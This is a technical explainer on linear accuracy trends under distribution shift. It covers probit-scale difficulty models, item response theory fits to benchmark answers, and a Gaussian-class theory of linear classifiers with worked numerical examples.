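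This happens because a small gain in skill mostly corrects answers on examples near the limit of what the classifier can do. For an accurate classifier, few examples in the original test set are that hard, so the gain adds little to its accuracy. The new test set has more examples at that level, so the same gain adds more there. A weak classifier's limit lies among easier examples, which the new test set has fewer of, so the gain adds less to its accuracy on the new test set than on the original.

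A uniform increase in difficulty would produce slopes above 1 when accuracy is plotted without transformation, with a smaller slope on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that robustness improves with accuracy, though less so on ImageNet. The seven CIFAR-10 classifiers in their summary table lose between 2.9 and 12.5 percentage points of accuracy, but on the probit scale they all fall by 0.42 to 0.47. The eight ImageNet classifiers in the table fall by 0.31 to 0.36 on that scale.

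Nearly constant displacements reproduce the plain slopes. A displacement of 0.45 predicts a slope of 1.76 between the weakest and strongest of the seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose original accuracies are 85.6% and 98.4%. The measured slope is 1.75. For ImageNet, a displacement of 0.35 predicts a slope of 1.13 between AlexNet, at 56.5%, and the best network, at 82.9%. The measured slope is 1.07. Applying the larger CIFAR-10 displacement to the ImageNet classifiers raises the predicted slope only to 1.15. Most of the difference between the two benchmarks' slopes therefore comes from the CIFAR-10 classifiers' higher accuracies, and there is little sign that these classifiers gain robustness faster.

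If a difference in difficulty between the two test sets causes the steep slope, removing that difference should bring the slope closer to 1. When Engstrom and colleagues corrected the new ImageNet accuracies for the mismatch in selection frequency, the slope on plain axes fell from 1.13 (± 0.05) to 1.01 (± 0.09). This result agrees with the difficulty model but is weak evidence for it, because any correction that brings all the points close to the diagonal also brings the slope close to 1.

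The slope is 1 even if the sum of difficulty and noise isn't normally distributed. If the sum has cumulative distribution function G, accuracy is G(s) on the original test set and G(s − d) on one where every example is harder by d. Transforming both axes by the inverse of G gives a line with slope 1 and displacement d. The right transformation is the probit if the distribution is normal and the logit if it is logistic.

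*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same structure to whole benchmarks. It places model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on a single scale and treats each score as an S-shaped function of the difference between the two. If that function had the same shape for every benchmark, applying its inverse to the scores on any two benchmarks would put them on a line of slope 1. The paper justifies this choice mainly by its simplicity, so its use of the structure isn't independent evidence that difficulty works this way.

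### Probit slopes other than 1

In the Gaussian model, a change in average difficulty changes the intercept of the probit line but not its slope, so a slope other than 1 means the spread of difficulty has changed. The slope is below 1 if the new test set is more varied in difficulty than the original, and above 1 if it is less varied.

Suppose the mean stays the same and σ doubles from 1 to 2. The slope is √2/√5, or 0.63, and the intercept is zero, so the line crosses the diagonal at 50% accuracy. A classifier with 90% accuracy falls to 79%, while one with 20% accuracy rises to 30%. The new test set has more very hard examples, which lower the strong classifier's accuracy, and more very easy ones, which raise the weak classifier's.

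The ImageNet experiments allow a rough check of this interpretation. Besides the matched test set, Recht and colleagues built one from the ten images in each class that workers selected most often. These images should be easier on average and also more alike in difficulty, so a plot of accuracy on this easy set against accuracy on the matched set should have a probit slope above 1. Four classifiers for which the paper gives both accuracies are:

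| Classifier | Matched set | Easy set | Gain in probit units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-vector model (pre-deep-learning) | 24.1% | 34.2% | 0.30 |
| AlexNet | 44.0% | 58.2% | 0.36 |
| ResNet-152 | 67.0% | 80.3% | 0.41 |
| PNASNet | 72.2% | 83.9% | 0.40 |

The line from the first classifier to the last has a slope of 1.08, with a sampling error of about ± 0.04. The slope differs from 1 in the predicted direction, but the result depends heavily on the Fisher-vector model. Without it, the slope is 1.06 and the error about ± 0.07, so we can't rule out a slope of 1. The Fisher-vector model also works very differently from the three neural networks, and may benefit less from clear photographs.

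The probit slopes below 1 that Miller and colleagues found for question answering are harder to interpret as a change in how much difficulty varies. Taken literally, the slope of 0.83 for new Wikipedia passages means that σ² + 1 is 45% larger for the new questions than for the original ones. Yet they built that test set to closely match the original, and average scores on the two differ by only about 1.5 points. One possible reason for the low slope is that they measured F1, which gives partial credit, while the difficulty model treats every answer as either right or wrong. Adaptation to the old test set could also lower the slope by inflating the best systems' original scores, although Miller and colleagues found no sign of it. A slope below 1 is therefore not enough to show that difficulty has become more varied.

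### What the model assumes

Recht and colleagues offer their model as an illustration of how a small change in the data could lower every classifier's accuracy and still leave a linear relation. They hope it will suggest experiments, but warn that it "should not be seen as the true explanation". The derivation rests on three main assumptions, and the relation may not be linear if any of them is wrong.

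The first assumption is that a single scale of difficulty applies to all classifiers and to both test sets. If one classifier had trouble with dark photographs and another with cluttered ones, a shift toward dark photographs would lower the first classifier's accuracy much more than the second's, and the points would scatter. A new example must also be as hard for each classifier as an old example of the same difficulty. If the new images contained something that classifiers handle badly for reasons unrelated to the difficulty τ, a single skill value would no longer describe a classifier on both test sets.

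This scale may not match what people find hard. In a small experiment, nine graduate students labelled the CIFAR-10 images that classifiers most often got wrong, about 5% of each test set. On average, the students scored 0.8 points higher on the new images than on the original ones. The study was preliminary, but it suggests that the new test set is harder for classifiers without being harder for people.

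Normality is the second assumption. Suppose instead that difficulty takes only two values, 0 for easy examples and 3 for hard ones, and that the share of hard examples rises from 10% to 50%. The chance of a right answer is still Φ(s − τ). As skill increases, the points follow a curve on probit axes:

| Skill | Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Probit slope from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
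| 0 | 45.0% | 25.1% | – |
| 1 | 76.0% | 43.2% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 89.5% | 56.8% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 94.9% | 74.9% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 98.4% | 92.1% | 1.44 |

Classifiers with a skill of 2 get nearly all the easy examples right but still fail on most of the hard ones. As skill rises further, almost all the gains in accuracy come from hard examples, which are five times as common in the new test set, so the curve turns upward. Two well-separated levels of difficulty produce a clear bend even though the same examples are hard for every classifier. A straight probit line over a wide range of accuracies is evidence against such a gap in difficulty.

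The third assumption is that the chance of a right answer falls off equally steeply with difficulty for every classifier. Without it, each classifier needs a steepness a as well as a skill, and its chance of being right becomes Φ(a(s − τ)). The same derivation then gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1/a²))

If every example becomes harder by d, the displacement is d/√(σ² + 1/a²), which is smaller for classifiers with a lower a. With σ = 1 and d = 0.57 as before, a classifier with a = 1 that scores 90% on the original test set falls to 81%, while one with a = 0.5 and the same original accuracy falls to 85%. If the reference classifiers all have a = 1, the second classifier has an effective robustness of almost 4 points. Its accuracy falls less because its errors depend less on difficulty.

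## Do real test examples share one difficulty scale?

Accuracy is an average over examples, so it can't show whether they share one difficulty scale. Testing that requires a table with a row for each model, a column for each example, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for right or wrong. Researchers can then see whether models agree on which examples are hard, how difficulty is distributed, and whether better models ever do worse on an example.

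### Fitting a scale to the answers

Psychometricians analyse exam results in this form with item response theory. One common version, the two-parameter logistic model, gives each test-taker a skill s and each question a difficulty τ and a steepness a:

chance of a right answer = 1/(1 + exp(−a(s − τ)))

The steepness a sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer changes around the point where skill equals difficulty. Statistical software estimates all these numbers from the table of answers. This is the difficulty model of Recht and colleagues with a logistic curve in place of Φ and one extra number per example.

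That extra number matters in practice. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which test, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests. A statistical test rejected the assumption that all questions are equally steep on all eight benchmarks, and within each benchmark the steepest questions were about ten times as steep as the shallowest.

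This failure can make the trend curved on probit axes, but all the models will still lie on one curve. As long as each model has a single skill level, and more skill helps on every example, accuracy on either test set is an increasing function of skill. Two models with the same original accuracy then have the same skill, and so the same shifted accuracy.

Scatter requires models to differ in more than one way, and tables of their answers show that they do. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the answers of more than 4,000 language models on six benchmarks. They preferred one with seven dimensions, consisting of a general skill that counts on every question and a separate skill for each benchmark. They call a single dimension "untenable", but it predicted answers held back from the fitting fairly well. It ranked a right answer above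 a wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the seven-dimensional structure. Some pairs of questions were more closely related than even the seven-dimensional structure could explain.

For the safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three dimensions. The first explained 47% of the variation between models, and all three together explained 77%. Scores on two of the benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with scores on one that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The trend in a plot of models' scores on either of those two benchmarks against their scores on the third would slope downward.

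Counts of this kind depend on the method and on the models included. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) computed an "effective dimensionality" for each of 22 benchmarks, which equals 1 if one pattern accounts for all the differences between models and K if K patterns contribute equally. It was 1.5 for a benchmark of function calling, 6.8 for a broad knowledge test and 7.9 for a set of software repairs. Sha and Zhao treat these figures as upper bounds, because they estimate that using tables of ones and zeros inflates the count by a factor of about two.

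The evidence for image classifiers is thinner. *On Evaluation of Vision Datasets and Models using Human Competency Frameworks* (Ramachandran, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) fitted one-dimensional models to the ImageNet answers of 91 networks, some of them only partly trained. Ranking the networks by estimated skill gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99. This is little evidence that one scale is enough, because with equal steepness the estimated skill depends only on the number of right answers. Better evidence for a shared scale is that ten well-chosen images ranked the networks in much the same order as all 50,000, with a rank correlation of 0.85. In preliminary results, though, models with several dimensions fitted the data better.

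### Trivial and impossible images

The straight probit line also depends on how difficulty is distributed. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained 13 networks on ImageNet, most of which differed from a standard design in one respect, such as the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate or the order of the data. The networks' accuracies ranged from 65.9% to 71.5%. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the test images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%, so any two networks could differ only on the remaining 37.5%. If every image were equally hard and the networks erred independently, all 13 would be right on less than 1% of the images and would almost never all be wrong.

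The pattern held for 11 models that Meding and colleagues chose to be as different as possible, including a heavily compressed network, a recurrent one and one trained on images with captions. On 46.0% of the images, all but one of the models were right, and on 11.5%, all but one were wrong. Wrong labels explained only a small part of this second, "impossible" group.

A histogram of how many networks get each image right therefore has a tall peak at each end. A single normal distribution of difficulty, which has only one peak, is enough to produce this histogram. For 13 networks of equal skill with 69% accuracy, let difficulty have standard deviation σ, measured in units of the noise specific to each network. With σ = 3, the difficulty model predicts that all 13 are right on about 48% of images and all wrong on about 14%, which matches both measured shares with one adjustable number. This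 happens because most images are so far above or below the networks' skill that the noise rarely changes the answer. The estimate of σ comes from networks that resemble each other, and a more varied collection would have more individual noise and so a smaller σ.

If difficulty did have two peaks, the trend would bend, as in the earlier example with two levels of difficulty. On plain axes, its slope at skill s is

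slope = f₂(s)/f₁(s)

where f₁ and f₂ are the densities of difficulty plus noise in the original and new test sets. As skill rises through the easy peak, this ratio is close to the ratio of the two sets' shares of easy examples. As skill rises through the hard peak, it is close to the ratio of their shares of hard examples. In that example, where the share of hard examples rises from 10% to 50%, the slope goes from about 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, to about 0.5/0.1, or 5. The ImageNet models of Recht and colleagues show nothing like this. From 35% to 83% original accuracy, the drop on the new test set stays between about 10 and 13 points, so the slope remains near 1.

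A milder form of two-peaked difficulty would be hard to detect. Suppose a share t of the original images is trivial for all the models in a plot and a share m is in between, and that the new test set has shares t′ and m′. If each model is equally accurate on both sets' in-between images, then

new accuracy = t′ + (m′/m)(original accuracy − t)

This line is straight on plain axes, so it is slightly curved on probit axes. It applies only to models that get all the trivial images right and all the impossible ones wrong, which in the 13-network experiment are those with accuracies between 48% and 86%. Within that range, this line and a probit line of slope 1 both fit the ImageNet results to within about a percentage point.

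### Difficulty as people judge it

The three ImageNet test sets that Recht and colleagues drew from one pool are close to an experiment on difficulty, because they differ only in how often workers selected the images as examples of their class. MatchedFrequency copies the original test set's selection frequencies class by class. Threshold0.7 takes ten images per class from those that at least 70% of workers selected, and TopImages takes the ten that workers selected most often. The gap in average accuracy between TopImages and MatchedFrequency is larger than the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. The linear trend still held on all three sets, as it should if the same change in difficulty affects every model.

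Selection frequency is only a rough measure of that difficulty. The original images averaged 0.71 and the Threshold0.7 images 0.85, yet models did better on the original images. Some of the mismatch is measurement error. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers instead of roughly ten, the original test set averaged 0.852 and MatchedFrequency 0.807, which reverses the order Recht and colleagues had found.

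People can also judge which images are hard for networks. Meding and colleagues showed observers pairs of images, one trivial for the networks and one impossible, and the observers picked the easier one 81.4% of the time. In a follow-up, images with several kinds of object, no clear main subject or an odd presentation were harder for the networks. Average accuracy was 61% on normally presented images and 34% on very oddly presented ones. No single factor explained the difference between trivial and impossible images. If difficulty is the sum of many small causes, it would tend towards a normal distribution, which fits the difficulty model. But a shift that changed only one cause, such as the number of objects, could lower some models' accuracy more than others'.

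### Models that differ in steepness

In item response theory, steepness usually belongs to the question. If it belongs to the model instead, the points no longer have to lie on one curve. Multiplying the top and bottom of the earlier formula for this case by a gives

accuracy = Φ(a(s − μ)/√(1 + a²σ²))

Solving for s on the original test set (μ₁, σ₁) and substituting the result into the formula for the new one (μ₂, σ₂) gives

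z₂ = u(a)·z₁ + v(a)

u(a) = √(1 + a²σ₁²)/√(1 + a²σ₂²)

v(a) = a(μ₁ − μ₂)/√(1 + a²σ₂²)

The equation no longer contains skill but still contains the steepness a, so each value of a has its own line. If the spread of difficulty stays the same, all the lines have slope 1 and together form a band of constant width on probit axes. If the spread changes, the lines have different slopes and fan out.

The width of the band depends on σ. In the table below, every model has an original accuracy of 75%, and the shift lowers the accuracy of a model with a = 1 by 0.35 probit units, a typical figure for the new ImageNet test set.

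| Steepness a | Shifted accuracy, σ = 1 | Shifted accuracy, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| 1 | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| 2 | 59.2% | 62.2% |

With σ = 1, a fourfold range of steepness spreads equally accurate models over 8 points. With σ = 3, the value that fits the 13 networks, it spreads them over only 2, because steepness scales the noise and differences in difficulty then outweigh the noise. Recht and colleagues' eight ImageNet classifiers have a narrow range of displacements (0.31 to 0.36 probit units). Their steepness could vary fourfold and still produce that range if σ = 3, but it would have to lie between about 0.8 and 1.1 if σ = 1. A narrow trend is therefore weak evidence that models have equal steepness.

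*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two language models that each answer 83.3% of the questions correctly. One does unusually well on the harder questions, while the other is right mostly on the easier ones. A fitted item response model puts their skills at 1.2 and 0.6, respectively. In the formula above, the first model would have the lower steepness and should lose less accuracy on a test set with more hard questions.

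### Examples on which better models do worse

Every version of the model so far assumes that more skill never lowers the chance of classifying an example correctly. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, tested this on individual examples. They trained each network design many times (50 on CIFAR-10), saved the networks at many stages of training, and recorded how often networks with a given overall accuracy classified a given image correctly. An image's accuracy profile is the curve showing accuracy on that image as a function of overall accuracy p.

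The difficulty model makes a definite prediction about these profiles. A network with overall accuracy p has skill μ + √(σ² + 1)·Φ⁻¹(p), so its chance on an image of difficulty τ is

Φ(√(σ² + 1)·Φ⁻¹(p) + μ − τ)

On probit axes, the line for every image should rise with the same slope, √(σ² + 1), and harder images should have lower lines. The lines never cross, so the order of difficulty should be the same for all networks.

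Many real profiles do rise. Kaplun and colleagues found easy images that even poor networks classify correctly, hard images that even the best networks get wrong, and "compatible" images, on which accuracy roughly tracks overall accuracy. If accuracy on an image tracked overall accuracy exactly, its profile would have a slope of 1, and the model's slopes are all steeper than that when σ is above zero. This again suggests that examples differ in steepness.

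Other profiles fall over part of their range, which the difficulty model doesn't allow. For example, weak networks classify one photograph of corn cobs as a honeycomb, while networks of middling accuracy rule out honeycomb but don't yet settle on corn. Wrong or ambiguous labels explain only some of the falling profiles. Kaplun and colleagues added up the drops along each profile and called an image non-monotone if the total exceeded 0.1. By this measure, a noticeable share of the images in the standard test sets is non-monotone, though that share includes images with faulty labels.

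They then built a test set from such images. They kept only the CINIC-10 test images that a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, classified correctly, which screens out most wrong labels. Of these, they took the 100 images in each class whose profiles fell most for one network design, ResNet-18. Networks that improved from 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10 lost about 20 percentage points on the resulting 1,000 images, called CIFAR-10-Neg. The same happened with a second design, DenseNet-121, which wasn't used to choose the images, so the reversal isn't an artifact of selecting them with ResNet-18.

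On CINIC-10 as a whole, the linear trend is among the tightest known, with an R² of 0.991. A test set can contain some reversed examples and still show a tight trend, because they only lower the slope. If each extra point of original accuracy raises accuracy on ordinary examples by one point and lowers it on reversed examples by one point, the slope on plain axes is 1 − 2r, where r is the share of reversed examples. With 10% reversed examples, the slope is 0.8 and the line is still straight. The trend turns downward only when more than half are reversed. That threshold is higher if accuracy on the ordinary examples rises faster, which would explain how the chest X-rays of Salaudeen and colleagues could show a rising trend overall even though the trend was falling on a subset with three quarters of the images.

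Reversal also depends on how the networks were trained. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, almost no CIFAR-10 test images were non-monotone, and accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg rose with accuracy on CIFAR-10. An image can therefore be reversed for one group of models and ordinary for another, so a single difficulty value per image can't describe both groups.

### How large a second skill the trend allows

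Tables of models' answers take several dimensions to describe, yet many accuracy trends are very tight. Both can be true because extra skills scatter the points only if the shift changes how much those skills count. If both test sets require the same skills in the same proportions, the combination behaves much like a single skill.

Suppose that the new images also draw on a second skill k, with weight λ, which the original images don't need. The new probit accuracy is then

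z₂ = (s + λk − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1)

If k is unrelated to s across the models, the trend has

R² = Var(s)/(Var(s) + λ²Var(k))

so the spread of λk, relative to the spread of s, is √(1/R² − 1). Applied to four of the fits that Miller and colleagues reported, this gives:

| Shift | R² | Spread of the second skill relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to its rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 0.06 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.984 | 0.13 |
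| Wildlife photographs, new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 0.37 |
| The same, models trained on the photographs alone | 0.536 | 0.93 |

These are upper limits, because sampling error and unequal steepness also add scatter. For the rebuilt ImageNet test set, a single difficulty scale is nearly enough to predict accuracy, even if it describes individual answers imperfectly. Among wildlife models without pretraining, skill at recognising animals in images from new cameras could vary almost as much as general skill.

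The second skill, k, could also decline as the first, s, improves. If k = −cs, shifted accuracy depends on (1 − λc)s, so the trend slopes downward when λc exceeds 1. Networks trained from scratch show a downward trend on CIFAR-10-Neg.

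## Gaussian classes and linear classifiers

The difficulty model gives each classifier a skill and each example a difficulty without explaining where either comes from. Miller and colleagues derived a probit line from an explicit data distribution and shift, both simple enough to calculate any linear classifier's accuracy before and after the shift. The data are far simpler than photographs, but one can change a single part of the set-up and check whether the probit line still holds.

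### The accuracy of a linear classifier

The two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, are equally common. An input x is a list of d numbers, called features, and in the original distribution

x = yμ + σε

where μ is a fixed vector and ε is noise made of d independent standard normal variables. The classes are therefore two round clouds of the same width, centred at μ and −μ.

A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and predicts the sign of the total. If θ is the vector of weights, the total is θᵀx, and the prediction is right when yθᵀx is positive. Substituting the formula for x gives

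yθᵀx = θᵀμ + σyθᵀε

The last term is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The chance that the whole expression is positive is

accuracy = Φ(θᵀμ/(σ‖θ‖))

On a probit axis, the classifier's accuracy is z = θᵀμ/(σ‖θ‖) = (‖μ‖/σ)·cos φ, where φ is the angle between θ and μ. For a fixed ‖μ‖/σ, accuracy therefore depends only on this angle. If ‖μ‖ is 2σ, accuracy is 97.7% when θ points along μ, 84.1% when the angle is 60 degrees, and 50% when it is 90 degrees.

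The probit scale follows here from the normal noise, so it doesn't have to be chosen to fit the plots. The scale should also be approximately right for other kinds of noise, because a weighted sum of many independent features is close to normal unless a few dominate.

### A shift in a random direction

The shift changes both the centres and the width of the clouds:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ

σ′ = γσ

The numbers α, β and γ are positive, and Δ is a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction. An α below 1 brings the classes closer together, a γ above 1 widens the clouds, and βΔ moves the centres in a direction unrelated to μ. Putting the new values into the accuracy formula gives

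z′ = (α/γ)·z + (β/(γσ))·θ̂ᵀΔ

where θ̂ is θ rescaled to length 1. The first term is a probit line with slope α/γ and no intercept. The second is the classifier's distance from that line, and Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues bounds it. For a θ that doesn't depend on Δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|z′ − (α/γ)·z| ≤ (β/(γσ))·√(2 log(2/δ)/d)

To prove this, we need to show that θ̂ᵀΔ is small. Every direction is equally likely for Δ, so θ̂ᵀΔ has the same distribution whatever θ̂ is, and we can let θ̂ point along the first axis. The product is then Δ₁, the first coordinate of Δ. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and have equal averages, so the average of Δ₁² is 1/d and its typical size is 1/√d. In 100,000 dimensions that is about 0.003, which means that a random direction is usually within a fraction of a degree of a right angle to θ. A standard inequality for points on a sphere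 makes this precise:

P(|Δ₁| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/2)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives t = √(2 log(2/δ)/d), which completes the proof.

For d = 100,000, β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.0086 and the bound is 0.0043 probit units. That is less than 0.2 percentage points at any accuracy. Replacing δ with δ/N makes the bound cover N classifiers at once. For 1,000 classifiers, the bound rises only to 0.0073, because N appears inside a logarithm.

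A noise vector in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d, so the typical deviation, β/(γσ√d), is the length of the sideways shift divided by the typical length of the shifted noise. A large sideways shift has little effect on a linear classifier's accuracy if the examples lie much farther from their class centre than the length of the shift.

The theorem applies to a linear classifier trained by any procedure that uses only samples from the original distribution, because the resulting θ is independent of Δ. Changing the amount of data, the loss function or the regularisation therefore moves the classifier along the line, as happened with many other kinds of model in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

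The theorem also holds without a shared scale of difficulty. Two classifiers can be at the same angle to μ but otherwise point in unrelated directions, so that different noise causes their errors. If the length of μ is much greater than σ, both can be 90% accurate with nearly independent errors and still lie on the line. A tight line therefore doesn't require shared errors, but real image classifiers share far more of their errors than these two do, and the Gaussian model doesn't explain why.

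### The simulation

Miller and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. They trained logistic and ridge regression, two standard linear methods, on 30 to 100 examples, and limited them to between 50 and 3,000 of the features to obtain classifiers of different accuracy. The linear classifiers closely followed the predicted line of slope 0.7, on which an original accuracy of 90% corresponds to a shifted accuracy of 81.5%.

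The simulation used a μ of length 1 and a σ of about 0.032, much smaller than the σ in the calculation above. The smaller σ makes the classes easy to separate when all features are available, but raises the 95% bound to 0.14 probit units, or up to 5 percentage points. The typical deviation is about 0.05 probit units, which is 2 percentage points near 50% accuracy and 1 point near 90%.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests fell on the same line, although they aren't linear and Theorem 1 doesn't cover them. Miller and colleagues suggest that a similar analysis might apply if their boundaries between the classes are nearly flat in this setting. The result makes it more plausible that the argument extends beyond linear classifiers, but only for data with this very simple structure.

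### Where real lines cross 50%

The predicted line has no intercept, so it passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%. No model should therefore score above 50% on one test set and clearly below it on the other. AlexNet is a counterexample, with 56.5% on the original ImageNet test set and 44.0% on the rebuilt one.

Fitted lines do not pass through the 50% point either. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports probit fits for neural networks on six shifts with a strong linear trend. The last two columns below are calculated from the slopes and intercepts of these fits.

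| Shifted test data | Slope | Intercept | Shifted accuracy at 50% original | Shifted accuracy at 10% original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (first rebuilt test set) | 0.842 | −0.216 | 41% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another rebuilt test set) | 0.768 | −0.287 | 39% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 41% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | 39% | 10.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 38% | – |
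| FMoW, later years | 0.952 | −0.163 | 44% | – |

Fits on the logit scale give similar results. According to those in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), an accuracy of 50% on the original test set corresponds to about 38% on both CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2.

But 50% is special in the theory only because it is chance level with two classes. A classifier that has learned nothing about μ is at chance both before and after the shift. With ten classes, the same reasoning suggests 10%, and all four CIFAR-10 lines pass within 0.3 percentage points of 10% on both axes. The agreement is striking because Baek and colleagues fitted the lines without requiring it. It doesn't confirm Theorem 1, though, because with ten classes accuracy is no longer Φ of a single ratio, and no one has derived a probit line through 10% from the Gaussian model.

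On ImageNet-V2 and the satellite images, the slopes are near 1 and the intercepts are clearly negative. These values are closer to the difficulty model's prediction for when every example becomes harder by the same amount.

### When the shape of the noise changes

So far the noise has been equally strong in every direction. In general, its covariance is a matrix Σ, with the variance of each feature on the diagonal and the covariances between features elsewhere. The noise in the total θᵀx then has variance θᵀΣθ, and the probit accuracy becomes

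z = θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣθ)

If the shift multiplies μ by α and Σ by γ², it multiplies every linear classifier's z by α/γ, so the linear relationship is exact in any number of dimensions. If the shift changes the shape of Σ, the factor depends on θ.

Two features are enough to show the difference. Let μ = (1, 0.2) and Σ = diag(1, 0.04), so the first feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in the positive class, and the second has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.2. Either feature alone gives z = 1, or 84.1% accuracy. Now add independent noise of variance 0.25 to each feature. The variance of the first grows from 1 to 1.25, but that of the second grows from 0.04 to 0.29, more than seven times its old value. The two values of z become

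1/√1.25 = 0.89

0.2/√0.29 = 0.37

and the accuracies 81.4% and 64.5%. If the added noise has covariance 0.25Σ instead, both variances grow by a quarter and both classifiers score 81.4%.

Classifiers that combine the features can even change places:

| Classifier | Weights | Original | Equal noise added | Noise proportional to Σ added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
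| Second feature only | (0, 1) | 84.1% | 64.5% | 81.4% |
| Best on the original data | (1, 5) | 92.1% | 75.4% | 89.7% |
| Best after equal noise | (1, 0.86) | 87.6% | 83.4% | 84.9% |

The best classifier on the original data puts a large weight on the second feature, which is precise but has a small range. The shift adds the same amount of noise to each feature, and this noise is large compared with the second feature's range. The classifier therefore becomes less accurate than one that was 8 points worse before the shift.

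For added noise of variance s² in every direction, Miller and colleagues compare the two variances:

θᵀΣ′θ/θᵀΣθ = 1 + s²‖θ‖²/θᵀΣθ

All linear classifiers lie on one line only if this ratio is the same for every θ, which requires Σ to be a multiple of the identity matrix, as it is for the round clouds. Otherwise, classifiers with small weights tend to lose less accuracy, because the new noise adds s²‖θ‖² to the total variance.

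They simulated this case with 500 features. The noise had variance 1/2 in 490 of them and 1/200 in the other ten. The shift added noise of variance 1/8, which multiplied the first variance by 1.25 and the second by 26. The linear trend disappeared, and models with a strong penalty on the sum of squared weights did best after the shift. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to concentrate the weight on few features, didn't give good shifted accuracy.

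The condition is strict because it covers every θ. A set of trained classifiers could still lie on a line when the covariance changes shape if they all relied on precise and noisy features in similar proportions. Theorems about high-dimensional regression also allow a wider range of covariance changes.

### Noise matched to CIFAR-10

This theory offers an explanation for why random pixel noise destroys the trend on CIFAR-10 while fog leaves it almost perfect. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so images vary much more in their broad patterns of light and dark than in their fine detail. Independent noise in every pixel adds the same amount of variance to both. It resembles the equal noise in the example, and should do most harm to models that rely on fine detail.

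Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of Gaussian noise of similar magnitude to the CIFAR-10 test images. One was independent across pixels, and the other had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. Across the same models, R² was 0.44 with independent noise and 0.93 with matched noise. The typical residual, as a fraction of the spread in shifted accuracy, is √(1 − R²), so it fell from about three quarters to about a quarter.

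This is the best evidence for the covariance condition, because the theory predicted the direction of the effect and the experiment changed little besides the noise's shape. The match to the theorem is not exact, however. The theorem concerns the covariance within each class, whereas the covariance of the whole dataset also includes the differences between class means. With two classes, noise of covariance c(Σ + μμᵀ) gives

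z′ = z/√(1 + c + cz²)

This is a curve instead of a line, but it still contains no θ, so the mismatch would bend the trend without scattering the points. The remaining scatter, at an R² of 0.93, must have other causes, and one may be that the models aren't linear in the pixels.

The account is also incomplete. Miller and colleagues found that for many image corruptions the trend is closer to linear on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but they did not explain why. They acknowledge that neither their theory nor the difficulty models can predict which real shifts will produce a linear trend.

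### Alignment inside a network

The last layer of a neural network is a linear classifier on features that the earlier layers compute, so the Gaussian condition may hold for those features even when it fails for pixels. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, using methods that adjust a trained network to unlabelled test images. Some layers rescale the network's internal signals using averages and variances recorded during training. The simplest method, BN_Adapt, replaces those averages and variances with ones computed from the shifted images.

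On CIFAR-10 with random pixel noise, R² across architectures was below 0.4 before adaptation and 0.99 after it. For each class, Kim and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between the feature means of original and noisy images, and between their covariance matrices. This similarity is 1 when two means or two matrices differ only in scale. Adaptation raised the average from 0.69 to 0.99 for the means and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the covariances. Networks with other kinds of rescaling layer, or none, had intermediate values of both similarity and R².

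They also estimated α and γ from the sizes of the feature means and covariances, which gives a predicted slope α/γ without using any accuracies. For BN_Adapt, the predicted slope was 0.751 and the slope of the fitted line was 0.758. In four other comparisons, which used a second adaptation method or varied the training and adaptation settings, the two slopes differed by 0.001 to 0.056.

Adaptation can produce the line even when much of the shift's effect remains. On ImageNet with another kind of pixel noise, the adapted models followed a tight line although their accuracy still fell by about 40 points. On the cancer-tissue images of Camelyon17, adaptation raised R² from 0.33 to 0.97.

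The slopes agree impressively well, but two gaps remain between these measurements and the theorem. First, a cosine similarity near 1 doesn't guarantee that the shape of the covariance is unchanged. In the two-feature example, adding equal noise to both features changes the covariance from diag(1, 0.04) to diag(1.25, 0.29). The cosine similarity between these matrices is 0.98, yet two classifiers that were equally accurate before the shift differ by 17 points after it. Cosine similarity mostly reflects the large variances, but a classifier can depend heavily on features with small variances.

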